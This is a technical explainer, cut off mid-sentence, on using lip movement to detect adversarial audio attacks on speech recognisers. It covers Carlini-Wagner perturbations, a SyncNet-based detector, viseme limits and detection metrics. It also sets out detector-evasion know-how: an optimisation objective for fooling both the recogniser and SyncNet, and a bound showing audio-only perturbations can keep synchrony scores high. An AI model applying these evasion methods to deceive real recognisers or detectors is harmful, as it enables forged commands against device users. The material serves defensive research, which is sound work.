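# Checking speech against lip movement to detect adversarial audio in speech recognition

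## What the check compares, and which attacks it could catch

Audio-visual consistency checking is a way to detect attacks on automatic speech recognition, the software that turns speech into text. It needs a camera as well as a microphone. A speaker's mouth movements carry some of the same information as the sound, so a program can compare the two and flag any mismatch.

A few researchers have tried this comparison against attacks on speech recognisers. Many more have tried it on deepfakes, here meaning videos in which somebody has replaced the voice or redrawn the mouth so that a person appears to say something they never said. The two problems overlap, but the classic attack on a recogniser, unlike these deepfakes, doesn't change the words a listener hears.

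### How a small perturbation changes a transcript

A speech recogniser works in stages, described in the survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A microphone turns the sound wave into a voltage, and a converter samples the voltage as a series of numbers. Software then filters the series, cuts it into short overlapping frames and computes for each frame a set of numbers, called features, that describe its frequency content. A statistical model maps the features to words. Older designs split this step between an acoustic model, a pronouncing dictionary and a language model. Newer end-to-end systems use a single model, according to *Sok*, a survey of voice-controlled devices (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

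DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, takes in 16,000 sound samples a second and groups them into 50 frames a second. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every letter, for the space and for a "blank" symbol. A decoder picks symbols, merges repeats and deletes blanks, so frames reading c, c, blank, a, t, t become "cat". The text depends on which symbols are most probable, and every sound sample slightly affects those probabilities.

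An attacker who has the network's parameters can therefore calculate, for each sample, whether nudging it up or down makes some chosen text more likely. Write $x$ for the original recording, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $t$ for the text the attacker wants and $C$ for the recogniser with its decoder. The targeted attack is then

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)=t,$$

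where $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$ is the peak level of the perturbation in decibels minus the peak level of the speech. In words: find the quietest addition that makes the recogniser output exactly $t$.

The constraint is awkward, because text changes in jumps and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty $\ell$ that shrinks as the target text becomes more probable:

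$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau.$$

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target relative to staying quiet. Each time the search finds a solution, the attacker lowers the ceiling $\tau$ and searches again, until no solution turns up. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) instead minimises the recogniser's loss on the target phrase while keeping the size of $\delta$ under a fixed limit $\epsilon$, rather than making $\delta$ as small as possible.

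Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong texts for each, and succeeded on every pair. The perturbation averaged −31 dB relative to the speech, so its peak was about 3% of the speech's peak. More recent recognisers are still vulnerable. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack, and a version designed to be harder for people to hear, on four types of recogniser, including OpenAI's Whisper. They used 100 English recordings per attack. In every configuration but one, at least 99 were transcribed as exactly the target sentence. The exception was a 16-bit Whisper model, where 92 were.

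For a lip-based check, whether listeners can still make out the original words matters more than whether they notice some noise. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reported that people could easily identify the perturbations of earlier attacks. It hid its own behind louder parts of the speech, an effect called auditory masking, and confirmed this with a human study. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured understanding more directly by having ten volunteers transcribe attacked speech. Their word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words actually spoken) was 5.47%, close to the 4.75% that a small version of Whisper scored on clean speech. On attacked speech, Whisper's rate was 75.43%. The panel was small, however, and the attack only garbles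 the transcript instead of producing a chosen one. It also rebuilds the sound from altered speech features instead of adding noise.

The attack's practical limits affect where a camera would help. Carlini and Wagner assumed full knowledge of the network and fed the altered file straight into it, without playing it through the air. *GhostPrefix* (2026) adds that early attacks needed a new perturbation for every utterance, advance knowledge of the speech, and tight timing. Some attacks still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room, but Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, judges that the earlier successes were not truly imperceptible. The attack is therefore best suited to a recording or stream that the attacker can alter after the person has spoken and before the recogniser receives it, and live speech to a device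 across a room is a much harder target.

### Three attacks and two comparisons

Adversarial audio is sound altered by a small, computed perturbation so that a speech recogniser transcribes something other than what a listener hears. For example, suppose a woman on camera says "call the nurse" and an attacker adds a perturbation to her speech. A listener still hears "call the nurse", but the recogniser outputs "open the door".

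With spliced audio, the recognizer transcribes the sound correctly. The attacker keeps the real video but replaces its soundtrack with other speech, so that a recording of somebody saying "open the door" plays over the picture of the woman asking for a nurse. The transcript then gives the false impression that she said "open the door". A loudspeaker that plays a command while she talks has a similar effect. The replacement voice may even be her own, cut from another recording, which leaves no mismatch of identity to detect. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes same-speaker and different-speaker splices separately in its deepfake test set.

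Injected speech is any speech or command that reaches the recogniser without being spoken by anyone in view. The user may be silent or out of the room while a voice comes from a television or a hidden loudspeaker. Some attackers use no audible sound, for instance by aiming a laser at the microphone.

A defender can use two comparisons against these attacks. One compares the sound with the speaker's mouth movements. A network converts short stretches of sound and the matching video frames of the mouth into lists of numbers, then measures how well they fit, without transcribing the speech. Ma and colleagues do this with SyncNet, a network trained to judge whether sound and lips are in sync, and test it on attacks against speech recognisers. Zong and colleagues compare sound and mouth frame by frame in deepfakes, also without a transcript.

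The other comparison is between the transcript and the speaker's lip movements. In *Lost in Translation*, which is also about deepfakes, Bohacek and Farid (2024) transcribe the audio with a recogniser and, independently, the video with automatic lip reading, then look for a mismatch between the texts. In *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches*, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2020) introduced an earlier, related method that looks for individual speech sounds that do not fit the mouth shape on screen.

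The table gives the expected result of each comparison, based on how each attack works and not on measurements.

| Attack | Acoustics against mouth | Transcript against mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial audio: a perturbation on the visible person's own speech | Little or no conflict, since the sound still carries the words on the lips | Conflict, since the text is the attacker's |
| Spliced audio, or other speech played over a visible talker | Conflict | Conflict |
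| Command while nobody in view speaks | Conflict: speech, but a still or absent mouth | Conflict: text from the audio, none from the lips |

The top row matters most for speech recognition. A perturbed recording of "call the nurse" still sounds like "call the nurse", and the speaker's jaw and tongue still move in time with it. A detector that compares only the sound with the mouth will therefore find little mismatch, and the better the attacker hides the perturbation, the less it will find. The contradiction appears only when the mouth movements are compared with the text the recogniser produces. Good results against spliced audio are therefore, by themselves, weak evidence that a detector can catch adversarial audio.

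Ma and colleagues instead argue that the added noise itself weakens the correlation between sound and picture, so a synchronisation score should drop even though the words have not changed. This is possible, because a synchronisation network is also a neural network, and noise too faint to bother a listener may still disturb it. But the detector would be responding to a side effect of the attack, and that effect should weaken as the noise gets quieter. Ma and colleagues also altered the video in their attacks, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to the audio.

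To catch adversarial audio, the transcript comparison must use the text that the attacked system is about to act on, whereas deepfake detection can use any good recogniser. This is because perturbations are often tuned closely to one model. When Pizarro and colleagues just switched one recogniser from 32-bit arithmetic to a 16-bit format, 83 of 100 attacks no longer produced the exact target sentence. A second, unrelated recogniser might well transcribe the perturbed recording as "call the nurse", which would match the lips, so the check would raise no alarm while the attacked system opened the door. The lip reader must also work from the video alone, because an audio-visual recogniser that takes in the perturbed sound could be biased towards the attacker's text.

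A few cases do not fit neatly into any one row. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as sentences of their choice. If such music plays while the woman sits silent, the sound contains no speech and her mouth does not move, so comparing the two may find nothing wrong, but the transcript contains a command that nobody mouthed. They also made DeepSpeech output nothing for real speech, in which case the mouth would move but the transcript would be empty. If a loudspeaker plays speech while a person is talking, the microphone picks up both voices, and part of the sound matches the lips. The spliced row also assumes that the attacker does not alter the video. Retalking, which regenerates the mouth to fit a new soundtrack, is meant to remove both conflicts.

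### What the lips leave out

Even a perfect view of the mouth is not enough to determine the words. A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, as p and b do in "pat" and "bat". A viseme is the visual counterpart. *Phoneme-to-viseme mappings* (Bear and Harvey, 2018) gives a working definition of it as "a set of phonemes which have identical appearance on the lips". The sounds p, b and m all begin with the lips pressed together, and they differ in what happens out of sight in the throat and nose, so "pat", "bat" and "mat" look the same.

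Researchers do not agree on one list of visemes. *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) uses 22, including one for silence. *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) uses 14, and groups n with k and g, whereas Jain and Harte group it with t and d. Both lists group p, b and m together. Consonant groups are mostly stable from list to list, while vowel groups vary more.

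This ambiguity lets some attacks go undetected. "Pay Matt" and "pay Pat" are the same sequence of visemes, so no lip-based comparison could catch an attack that swaps one name for the other in a spoken payment instruction. Longer changes are harder to hide. If an attack changes "call the nurse" to "open the door", the transcript contains a p, at which the speaker's lips should have closed, but the spoken phrase has no p, b or m. *NPVForensics* (2023) describes a deepfake test that checks whether the lips shut completely at each m, b and p. The same test would work for adversarial audio only if the list of phonemes came from the attacked transcript.

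The result also depends on how the defender measures the difference. *DiMoDif* (2024), a deepfake detector, illustrates the mismatch between the two texts with a normalised edit distance, which is the number of character edits divided by the combined length of the texts. It ranges from 0% for identical texts to 100% for completely different ones. If a swapped letter counts as one deletion and one insertion, "mat" and "bat" differ by 2 edits over 6 letters, or 33%, even though they look the same on the lips. If the defender first converts both words to visemes, the distance is zero.

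Machine lip reading adds errors of its own. Jain and Harte tested several lip-reading models on 2,189 isolated words. The best model got about 35% of them right, compared with 17% for human lip readers. A program that had no video, only the first three phonemes of each word, got 41% right, and Jain and Harte conclude that the models rely mainly on language patterns from their training data. One model read "acupuncture" as "anthropology". Isolated words are a hard test because they lack the context of a sentence, and on a standard benchmark of continuous speech the best systems now get fewer than 17% of words wrong. But if a lip reader fills gaps with likely words, its output will sometimes differ from a genuine transcript, and names and short commands give it little context. The best model's output matched 82% of the visemes, compared with about 35% of whole words, which is another reason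 to compare mouth shapes instead of spelling.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Genuine recordings also show some mismatch, so a detector gives each recording a score and flags only those beyond a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine recordings it flags.

In an invented example, nine recordings are scored by the percentage mismatch between transcript and lip movement. Five are genuine and score 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45. Four are attacks and score 25, 40, 70 and 80. With a threshold of 35, the detector flags three of the four attacks (a detection rate of 75%) and one of the five genuine recordings (a false alarm rate of 20%). A threshold of 22 catches every attack but doubles the false alarm rate to 40%. A threshold of 50 produces no false alarms but misses half the attacks.

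The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine recording, with ties counting as half. The example has four attacks and five genuine recordings, which gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The attack that scores 25 is higher than three genuine recordings, the one that scores 40 is higher than four, and the other two are higher than all five. The attack is therefore higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, an AUC of 0.85. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a synchronisation score, where low values are suspicious, the AUC counts the pairs in which the attack scores lower.

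A detector with a high AUC may still raise too many false alarms for everyday use. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a device that receives 200 genuine commands a day will reject two of them daily on average, possibly for years before anyone attacks it. Researchers must also choose the threshold using data other than the test recordings, or the results will overstate how well the detector works. Ma and colleagues and Zong and colleagues both set their thresholds on separate validation data.

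A camera has to improve on detectors that use sound alone, which work well against attackers who ignore them. On English recordings, Pizarro and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99 for DistriBlock, which measures the uncertainty in the recogniser's output. Their own method, which compares transcripts made at different numerical precisions, reached 0.86 to 0.94 on German recordings. When the attacker optimised against the defence, known as an adaptive attack, their method fell to 0.47 or 0.48, no better than chance, and DistriBlock fell from about 0.95 to about 0.7. Combining the two defences forced the attacker to add much louder noise but did not stop the attack. The main argument for adding a camera is that an attacker who can alter only the sound cannot change the picture of the mouth.

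## Scoring synchrony: the 2019 Imperial College detector

Ma and colleagues at Imperial College London posted their paper on the detector in December 2019 and revised it in February 2021. They call it the first work on detecting attacks on audio-visual speech recognition (AVSR), which transcribes speech from both audio and video of the speaker's mouth. Their detector runs each clip through SyncNet and flags it if the synchrony score is low.

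### How SyncNet scores a clip

Chung and Zisserman, in *Out of time* (2016), built SyncNet to correct a common fault in television, where sound and picture can be several hundred milliseconds apart. The network has two encoders, which each take 0.2 seconds of input. One takes sound, as 20 time steps of 13 numbers that describe the strength of different frequency bands. The other takes five greyscale video frames of the mouth. Each encoder turns its input into a list of 256 numbers, and the straight-line distance between the two lists measures how poorly the sound matches the mouth movement.

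Nobody had to label the training data. Chung and Zisserman used about 600 hours of BBC television and assumed that sound and picture were mostly in step. A genuine pair was a short piece of mouth video with its own sound. For a false pair they kept the video and took sound from up to two seconds away in the same clip. The voice was therefore the same in both kinds of pair, so the network couldn't succeed by matching voices to faces and had to rely on timing. Training minimised the error

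$$E=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\,y_n d_n^2+(1-y_n)\max(m-d_n,\,0)^2\,\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $d_n$ is the distance for pair $n$, $y_n$ is 1 for a genuine pair and 0 for a false one, and $m$ is a fixed margin. Genuine pairs add to the error whenever their distance is above zero, and false pairs only when they are closer than the margin. With an invented margin of 10, a false pair at distance 7 adds 3² = 9 to the sum, while one at distance 12 adds nothing. Words play no part in any of this.

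To score a clip, the program compares each five-frame window of the mouth with the sound at the same moment, then with the sound one frame earlier, one frame later, and so on up to a second in each direction. At 25 frames a second, that makes 51 offsets. Averaging over all the windows gives one mean distance $\bar d(k)$ for each offset $k$. When the sound belongs to the mouth, the mean distance dips sharply at the true offset. When the two are unrelated, it stays roughly flat. The synchronisation confidence is the depth of the dip:

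$$\text{confidence}=\operatorname{median}_k\,\bar d(k)-\min_k\,\bar d(k).$$

The synchrony score is about 6 to 7 in Chung and Zisserman's example plots of matching speech, and a face unrelated to the sound should score close to zero.

The distances in this table are invented, with seven offsets instead of 51 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Offset in frames | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | Median | Confidence |
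|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign clip | 13.1 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 − 6.5 = 6.3 |
| Attacked clip | 12.6 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.4 − 9.4 = 3.0 |

With a threshold of 4.5, the detector would accept the benign clip and flag the attacked one. Both clips have their smallest distance at offset 0, because the attack hasn't moved the sound in time, but the dip is shallower in the attacked clip. If the attack had raised all seven distances by the same amount, the median and the minimum would have risen together and the confidence would still be 6.3. The detector can therefore catch only perturbations that raise the distance at the true offset more than the distances at other offsets.

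A constant delay between sound and picture does little harm, because the search finds the dip wherever it is. *KeyFace* (2025), a paper on animating faces from speech, includes a test in which the confidence stayed the same until the shift reached about 400 milliseconds. This tolerance is useful for a detector because many genuine recordings have some delay.

Short clips are a bigger difficulty. Chung and Zisserman found the right offset, to within an error that people don't notice, 81% of the time from a single 0.2-second window. Averaging over a whole clip raised this to more than 99%. They also used SyncNet to identify who was talking in a recorded panel discussion. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is 100% when there are none. With averaging over 10 frames, the F1 scores for five speakers ranged from 83% to 98%. With averaging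 over 100 frames, or four seconds, all five reached at least 99.8%. The word clips that Ma and colleagues tested last only 1.16 seconds, or 29 frames, and many spoken commands are not much longer.

Clips this short cause a problem in the public SyncNet code. A copy on the code-sharing site Hugging Face fills in zeros wherever an offset reaches past the end of the recording. A 29-frame clip gives 24 mouth windows. At an offset of 13 frames, 13 of these are compared with zeros instead of real sound, and at a full second all 24 are. If the search covers a second each way, most of the comparisons at 26 of the 51 offsets are with padding. The distance from a mouth window to a row of zeros depends only on the picture, so the median would partly measure something unrelated to the sound. Ma and colleagues do not say how they handled the ends of clips.

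### The attacks on words and sentences

Ma and colleagues attacked two AVSR models, each trained on a different dataset. LRW (Lip Reading in the Wild) contains short clips from BBC television, and the recogniser identifies which of 500 words each clip contains. GRID contains studio recordings of volunteers reading six-word sentences with a fixed pattern of command, colour, preposition, letter, digit and adverb, such as "bin blue at A zero please".

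All the attacks were white-box, meaning that the attacker knew the recogniser's parameters, and all of them altered the sound and the picture together. On LRW the aim was just to make the recogniser choose a wrong word. The simpler of the two methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. Write $a$ for the audio, $v$ for the video and $L$ for the recogniser's error on the correct word. The attacked clip is then

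$$a'=a+\epsilon_A\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_a L),\qquad v'=v+\epsilon_V\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_v L).$$

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradients $\nabla_a L$ and $\nabla_v L$ to find the direction that increases the error. It then moves every audio sample by the full audio budget $\epsilon_A$ and every pixel by the full video budget $\epsilon_V$ in that direction.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and trimming any change that goes over the budget. Because it can change direction between steps, BIM usually degrades recognition more for the same budget. It also tends to change the recording less, since a sample that moves up at one step may move back down at the next.

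The project's sample page, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, lists audio budgets of 256, 512 and 1,024 and video budgets of 4, 8 and 16 for LRW. If these are in the usual units, where sound samples run from −32,768 to 32,767 and pixel brightness from 0 to 255, the largest audio budget is about 3% of full volume and the largest video budget is about 6% of the brightness range.

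Speech rarely fills the full volume range, though. In a recording that peaks at a quarter of full volume, a change of 1,024 is an eighth of the peak, or −18 dB, which is much louder than Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB. A change of 256 would be about −30 dB. FGSM also changes nearly every sample by the maximum amount, so its noise carries far more energy than a perturbation that only occasionally reaches the same peak.

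On GRID, the attacker tried to make the recogniser output a particular six-word sentence. The full attack required all six words, and the sample page gives its target as "lay red at C eight soon". The partial attack, with the target "bin blue at A zero please", allowed a word error rate of up to 50%, so three correct words were enough.

That is a loose criterion for a dataset with so few words. GRID has four options each for the command, colour, preposition and adverb, plus 25 letters and ten digits. If speakers chose every word at random, about 8% of sentences would share at least three words with any given target without any attack. The full attack is closer to the threat of someone planting a specific command, although even there the real and planted sentences have the same length and structure.

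### What the detector caught

Before the attacks, the LRW recogniser identified 97.20% of the words correctly. After BIM, it identified at most 0.07% correctly, according to the results table. (The running text gives a range of 0% to 7%, which is probably a slip.) Random guessing among 500 words would score 0.2%, so the recogniser did worse than chance, as expected from an attack that steers it away from the right answer.

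SyncNet separated the FGSM clips from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the budgets. It was worse at detecting the BIM clips, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.90, even though the recogniser got almost nothing right on them.

One simple explanation is the size of the changes. FGSM uses its whole budget at once, whereas BIM often doesn't reach its limit, particularly in the audio. With a video budget of 4, BIM's steps can change any sound sample by at most 320, so the audio budgets of 512 and 1,024 produce the same attack. With a video budget of 8, the maximum is 640, so part of the 1,024 budget still goes unused. Ma and colleagues list noise levels in decibels that are consistent with this arithmetic.

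It also means the BIM results can't show whether sound or picture affects the detector more. If the nominal audio budget is 1,024 and the video budget goes from 4 to 8, the limit on the picture doubles, but so does the actual limit on the sound, from 320 to 640. Either change could explain a rise in AUC. FGSM is a better test because its two budgets vary independently, but neither is ever zero.

On GRID, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.84 for the partial attacks and 0.83 to 0.90 for the full ones. Changing all six words probably takes more distortion than changing three, which would fit the pattern on LRW.

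However, the full attack often failed. It produced the exact target sentence in only 2% of cases at the least successful setting and 77% at the most successful, and Ma and colleagues do not say whether the AUC includes the failures. If it does, 98 of every 100 "attacks" counted at the least successful setting never produced the attacker's sentence, and detecting them is weak evidence that the detector would catch the other two. If the AUC covers only successful attacks, the figure for that setting is based on very few clips.

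### Is SyncNet detecting the attack or the noise?

The score does drop under attack, as Ma and colleagues predicted, but the drop has more than one possible cause.

SyncNet never receives the transcript, so the attacker's text can affect the score only indirectly. A perturbation computed for one network sometimes works on another, an effect called transfer. If the noise that makes the recogniser output "red" also pushes SyncNet's audio encoder towards the sound of "red", the score would reflect something close to the attacker's text. Alternatively, any noise of similar size, whether computed for an attack or random, may reduce SyncNet's confidence in the match.

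Plain noise is a plausible explanation, given how Chung and Zisserman trained SyncNet. They varied the volume of the training audio by up to 10% but otherwise left it alone, and their false pairs were ordinary speech at the wrong time, so nothing taught the network to ignore noise. The lower AUC for BIM also suggests noise, since a score that tracked the recogniser's mistakes should have fallen furthest for BIM. But limited transfer could explain the lower AUC too, because an iterative attack fits closely to the network it targets and may therefore have less effect on a different one.

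Later work on generated video has found that SyncNet's score changes for reasons unrelated to lip movement. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) reports that changing only the audio encoding of a set of talking-face videos changed SyncNet's distance and confidence scores by 0.4 on average and by as much as 1.2 in some clips, although people noticed no difference. Switching between two common video formats had a similar effect. A change of 1.2 is nearly a fifth of the 6 to 7 that Chung and Zisserman show for matching speech, and many video services routinely re-encode audio.

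Changes to the picture also affect the score. In *KeyFace*, it changed markedly when the researchers moved the frames sideways by 75 pixels or rotated them by 20 degrees. *Audio-driven Talking Face Generation with Stabilized Synchronization Loss* (2023) reports that the way a program crops the face affects the score too. None of these tests involved an attack on a speech recogniser, but they show that things other than attacks can lower the score.

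The score may also be poor at measuring small differences in lip movement. *A Comparative Study of Perceptual Quality Metrics for Audio-driven Talking Head Videos* (2024) compared several measures with people's choices between pairs of generated videos. Of the three measures based on SyncNet, only the time offset matched those choices moderately well; the confidence score did not. Comparing generated videos is harder than spotting a dubbed soundtrack, for which *THEval* still describes SyncNet as suitable. But any trace that adversarial audio leaves is likely to be small too.

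A simple control would have settled much of this. For each attacked clip, the experimenters could have made a second version in which every sound sample and pixel moves by the same amount as in the attack, but up or down at random. This noise should do far less damage to the recogniser. If SyncNet's confidence fell equally for both versions, the detector would be responding to noise in general, and would also flag genuine speech in a noisy room. If confidence fell much further for the attack, something about the computed pattern would be responsible. The experimenters could also have added the perturbation from one clip to a different clip, which keeps the texture of adversarial noise but breaks its connection to the particular speech. Ma and colleagues report neither comparison, so the share of the AUC that comes from noise alone is unknown.

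The lack of an audio-only attack in the tests is a larger gap for ordinary speech recognition. An attacker targeting an audio-only recogniser has no reason to alter the video, and altering it directly corrupts the input to SyncNet's visual encoder. The published figures don't show whether the drop in confidence comes mostly from the video or the audio. If it comes mostly from the video, the detector would do much worse against adversarial audio with clean video, whereas little would change if it comes mostly from the audio.

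*Push-Pull* (2022) showed that attacks can be tested separately through the sound, the picture and both together, though its targets were programs that decide who in a video is speaking. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on the synchronisation detector or independently replicated the work, although Ma and colleagues presented it in 2021 at ICASSP, a major conference on speech and signal processing. Zong and colleagues used SyncNet as a baseline in 2026, but on deepfakes, and they name the lack of audio-noise tests as a limitation of their study.

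### False alarms at a working threshold

Ma and colleagues give F1 scores as well as the AUC, but no false alarm rate at a fixed threshold. The F1 score can't stand in for one. If the task is to find attacks, it is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of attacks missed. Take 100 attacks and 100 genuine clips. A detector that catches 70 attacks and raises 5 false alarms has an F1 of 0.80. So does one that catches 80 and raises 20, and so does one that catches all 100 and raises 50. A user would find the first tolerable at best and the last useless. Even a program that flags every clip scores 0.67 on such a balanced test.

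The last column below gives rough estimates based on the AUC and on the assumption, made for illustration, that the scores of genuine and attacked clips follow two bell curves of equal width. The real shares could be higher or lower.

| Attack | Reported AUC | Attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate, if the assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on LRW words | 0.83–0.99 | 16–83% |
| BIM on LRW words | 0.77–0.90 | 10–30% |
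| Partial attack on GRID sentences | 0.74–0.84 | 8–18% |
| Full attack on GRID sentences | 0.83–0.90 | 16–30% |

On this estimate, the detector would reliably catch only the most easily detected FGSM attacks at a false alarm rate that people might accept. At that rate, an AUC of 0.90 would mean missing about seven attacks in ten.

Choosing a threshold for a new setting would also be awkward, because practice varies. Researchers who collect training videos often use SyncNet to discard clips whose sound doesn't match the face. *LatentSync* (2024) removed clips with a confidence below 3, while *M3SD* (2025) accepted clips with a confidence of 1 or more if the offset was small. The invented attacked clip above, at 3.0, would pass both filters. Nobody proposed these cut-offs for security, but they show that the score has no natural boundary between matching and mismatching speech.

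A threshold is also specific to one set-up. Chung and Zisserman searched a second in each direction, whereas *THEval* describes a search of ten frames each way, which changes the offsets that enter the median. Cropping and encoding also shift the score. Ma and colleagues used validation recordings from the same datasets as their test clips, so the results don't show how well the threshold would work with another camera. LRW is also an easy case for SyncNet because its clips come from BBC television, which SyncNet was trained on.

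### An attacker who knows about SyncNet

In all of these experiments, the attacker optimised against the recogniser and ignored the detector. SyncNet's code and trained weights are public, and its score comes from a neural network with usable gradients, so an attacker could optimise to fool the recogniser while keeping the synchronisation confidence high. Ma and colleagues did not test this adaptive attack, so their AUCs apply only to attackers who don't know about the check or don't try to evade it.

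Work on generated faces suggests that an attacker could manipulate the synchrony score. Wav2Lip, a program that redraws a speaker's mouth to fit new audio, was trained to score well on a version of SyncNet. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* reports that Wav2Lip gets top SyncNet scores, yet viewers who compared videos for realism rarely chose it. Some newer generators even score well above genuine recordings. However, Wav2Lip can repaint the whole mouth, which an attacker limited to tiny changes cannot do, and an attacker who can alter only the sound is even more constrained.

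## Attacks that restore synchrony: perturbed frames and regenerated mouths

An attacker who expects a program to compare the sound with the speaker's lips can shape the perturbation to fool the recogniser without lowering the synchrony score, or redraw the mouth to match the new sound. Researchers have published very little on the first method. Free software for the second has existed since 2020, and some of its successors now run faster than real time.

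### Adding the detector to the attack

Mishra, Gupta and Gupta (2021), in *DARE*, describe a targeted attack that aims to fool an AVSR model and a detection network at once, tested on the word clips of LRW. It is the closest published work to the adaptive test that Ma and colleagues left out. The only support for the claim is the authors' summary, which suggests that the joint attack is feasible but doesn't establish whether the detector was SyncNet, how much the attacker had to know, how often the attack succeeded or how much it distorted the clips.

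Because SyncNet has usable gradients, an attacker can add its score to the search for a perturbation. In general form (not necessarily the equation in DARE), the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\delta_A,\,\delta_V}\; L(a+\delta_A,\,v+\delta_V,\,t)+\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;\theta-s(a+\delta_A,\,v+\delta_V)\bigr),$$

with a limit on the size of both changes. Here $a$ and $v$ are the original sound and video, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_V$ are the changes to them, and $L$ is the recogniser's error on the attacker's text $t$. The synchronisation confidence is $s$, and $\theta$ is the attacker's guess at the alarm threshold. The second term is zero for any clip that would pass the check and grows as the score falls below the threshold. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search gives to it.

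The median and minimum in SyncNet's score do not prevent a gradient-based attack, because each selects one of the 51 distances and the attacker can follow the gradient of that distance. A defender who trains a private network instead of using the public one makes the attack harder, because the attacker must then optimise against a substitute and hope that the result also works on the private network.

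Detectors of adversarial examples have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors, most of them tested on images, by constructing new loss functions. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. In speech recognition, an adaptive attack reduced Pizarro and colleagues' detector to chance-level performance. None of these experiments involved lip movement, but they are a good reason not to rely on an AUC measured against attackers who ignore the detector.

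### What the second condition costs

Any perturbation that fools both networks also fools the recogniser. The smallest perturbation that fools both is therefore at least as large as the smallest one that fools the recogniser, and it may be much larger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quietest perturbation that yields "open the door" peaks at −31 dB relative to the speech but lowers the synchrony confidence to 4.0, below a threshold of 4.5. The quietest one that also passes the check peaks at −28 dB, about 1.4 times the amplitude. An attacker who can accept −28 dB still succeeds with the louder noise, but one who must stay below −30 dB fails on this clip, which lowers the attack's success rate. When Pizarro and colleagues combined two audio defences, attacks needed much louder noise. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for a synchrony check.

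Passing the synchrony check may take little extra effort with adversarial audio, because the sound still fits the lips and the attacker only has to preserve a good synchrony score. With spliced audio, the score starts near zero, so the attacker has to create a match.

The attacker may not even need the video. Suppose the attacker limits the perturbation so that none of the lists of numbers that SyncNet computes from the sound moves by more than $\eta$. By the triangle inequality, no distance between sound and mouth can then change by more than $\eta$, and neither can the mean distance at any offset. The median of those means moves by at most $\eta$ and so does the minimum, so

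$$\text{confidence after}\;\ge\;\text{confidence before}-2\eta.$$

The benign clip in the earlier invented table had a confidence of 6.3, above the threshold of 4.5. With $\eta=0.9$, the attacked clip would still score at least 4.5, regardless of the lip movements. An attacker could do this with the original audio and a copy of SyncNet's audio encoder, without seeing or changing the video.

No one has tested whether a perturbation can change the transcript while staying within such a limit. Even so, the argument weakens the case for using a synchrony score to defend against adversarial audio in particular, because an attacker who can alter only the sound may not need to alter the lip movements.

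### Wav2Lip: a generator trained on synchrony

Retalking replaces the mouth in each frame rather than adding small perturbations. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) introduced Wav2Lip, a program that does this for any face and any speech. For each frame, the network receives the face, a copy with the lower half masked out, and the matching piece of sound. It outputs the face with a new mouth, and the program pastes that face back into the video. Prajwal and colleagues intended Wav2Lip for dubbing, for example of translated lectures.

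Earlier generators mostly learned to reproduce the original frame pixel by pixel. The lips account for less than 4% of the reproduction error, so training improved the rest of the picture first. LipGAN, the immediate predecessor, began to reshape the lips only about halfway through training. Its second network, meant to penalise poor synchrony, was only 56% accurate at detecting mismatched sound and lips. Prajwal and colleagues suggest this was because the network looked at a single frame at a time, and because it trained alongside the generator on flawed images and so came to respond to visual faults instead of lip shapes.

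Their solution was to train a modified SyncNet first, on about 29 hours of real video, and then freeze it. It takes five colour frames of the lower face with the matching sound, and it was 91% accurate on the same test. If $u$ is its list of numbers for the mouth and $w$ its list for the sound, the estimated probability that they match is

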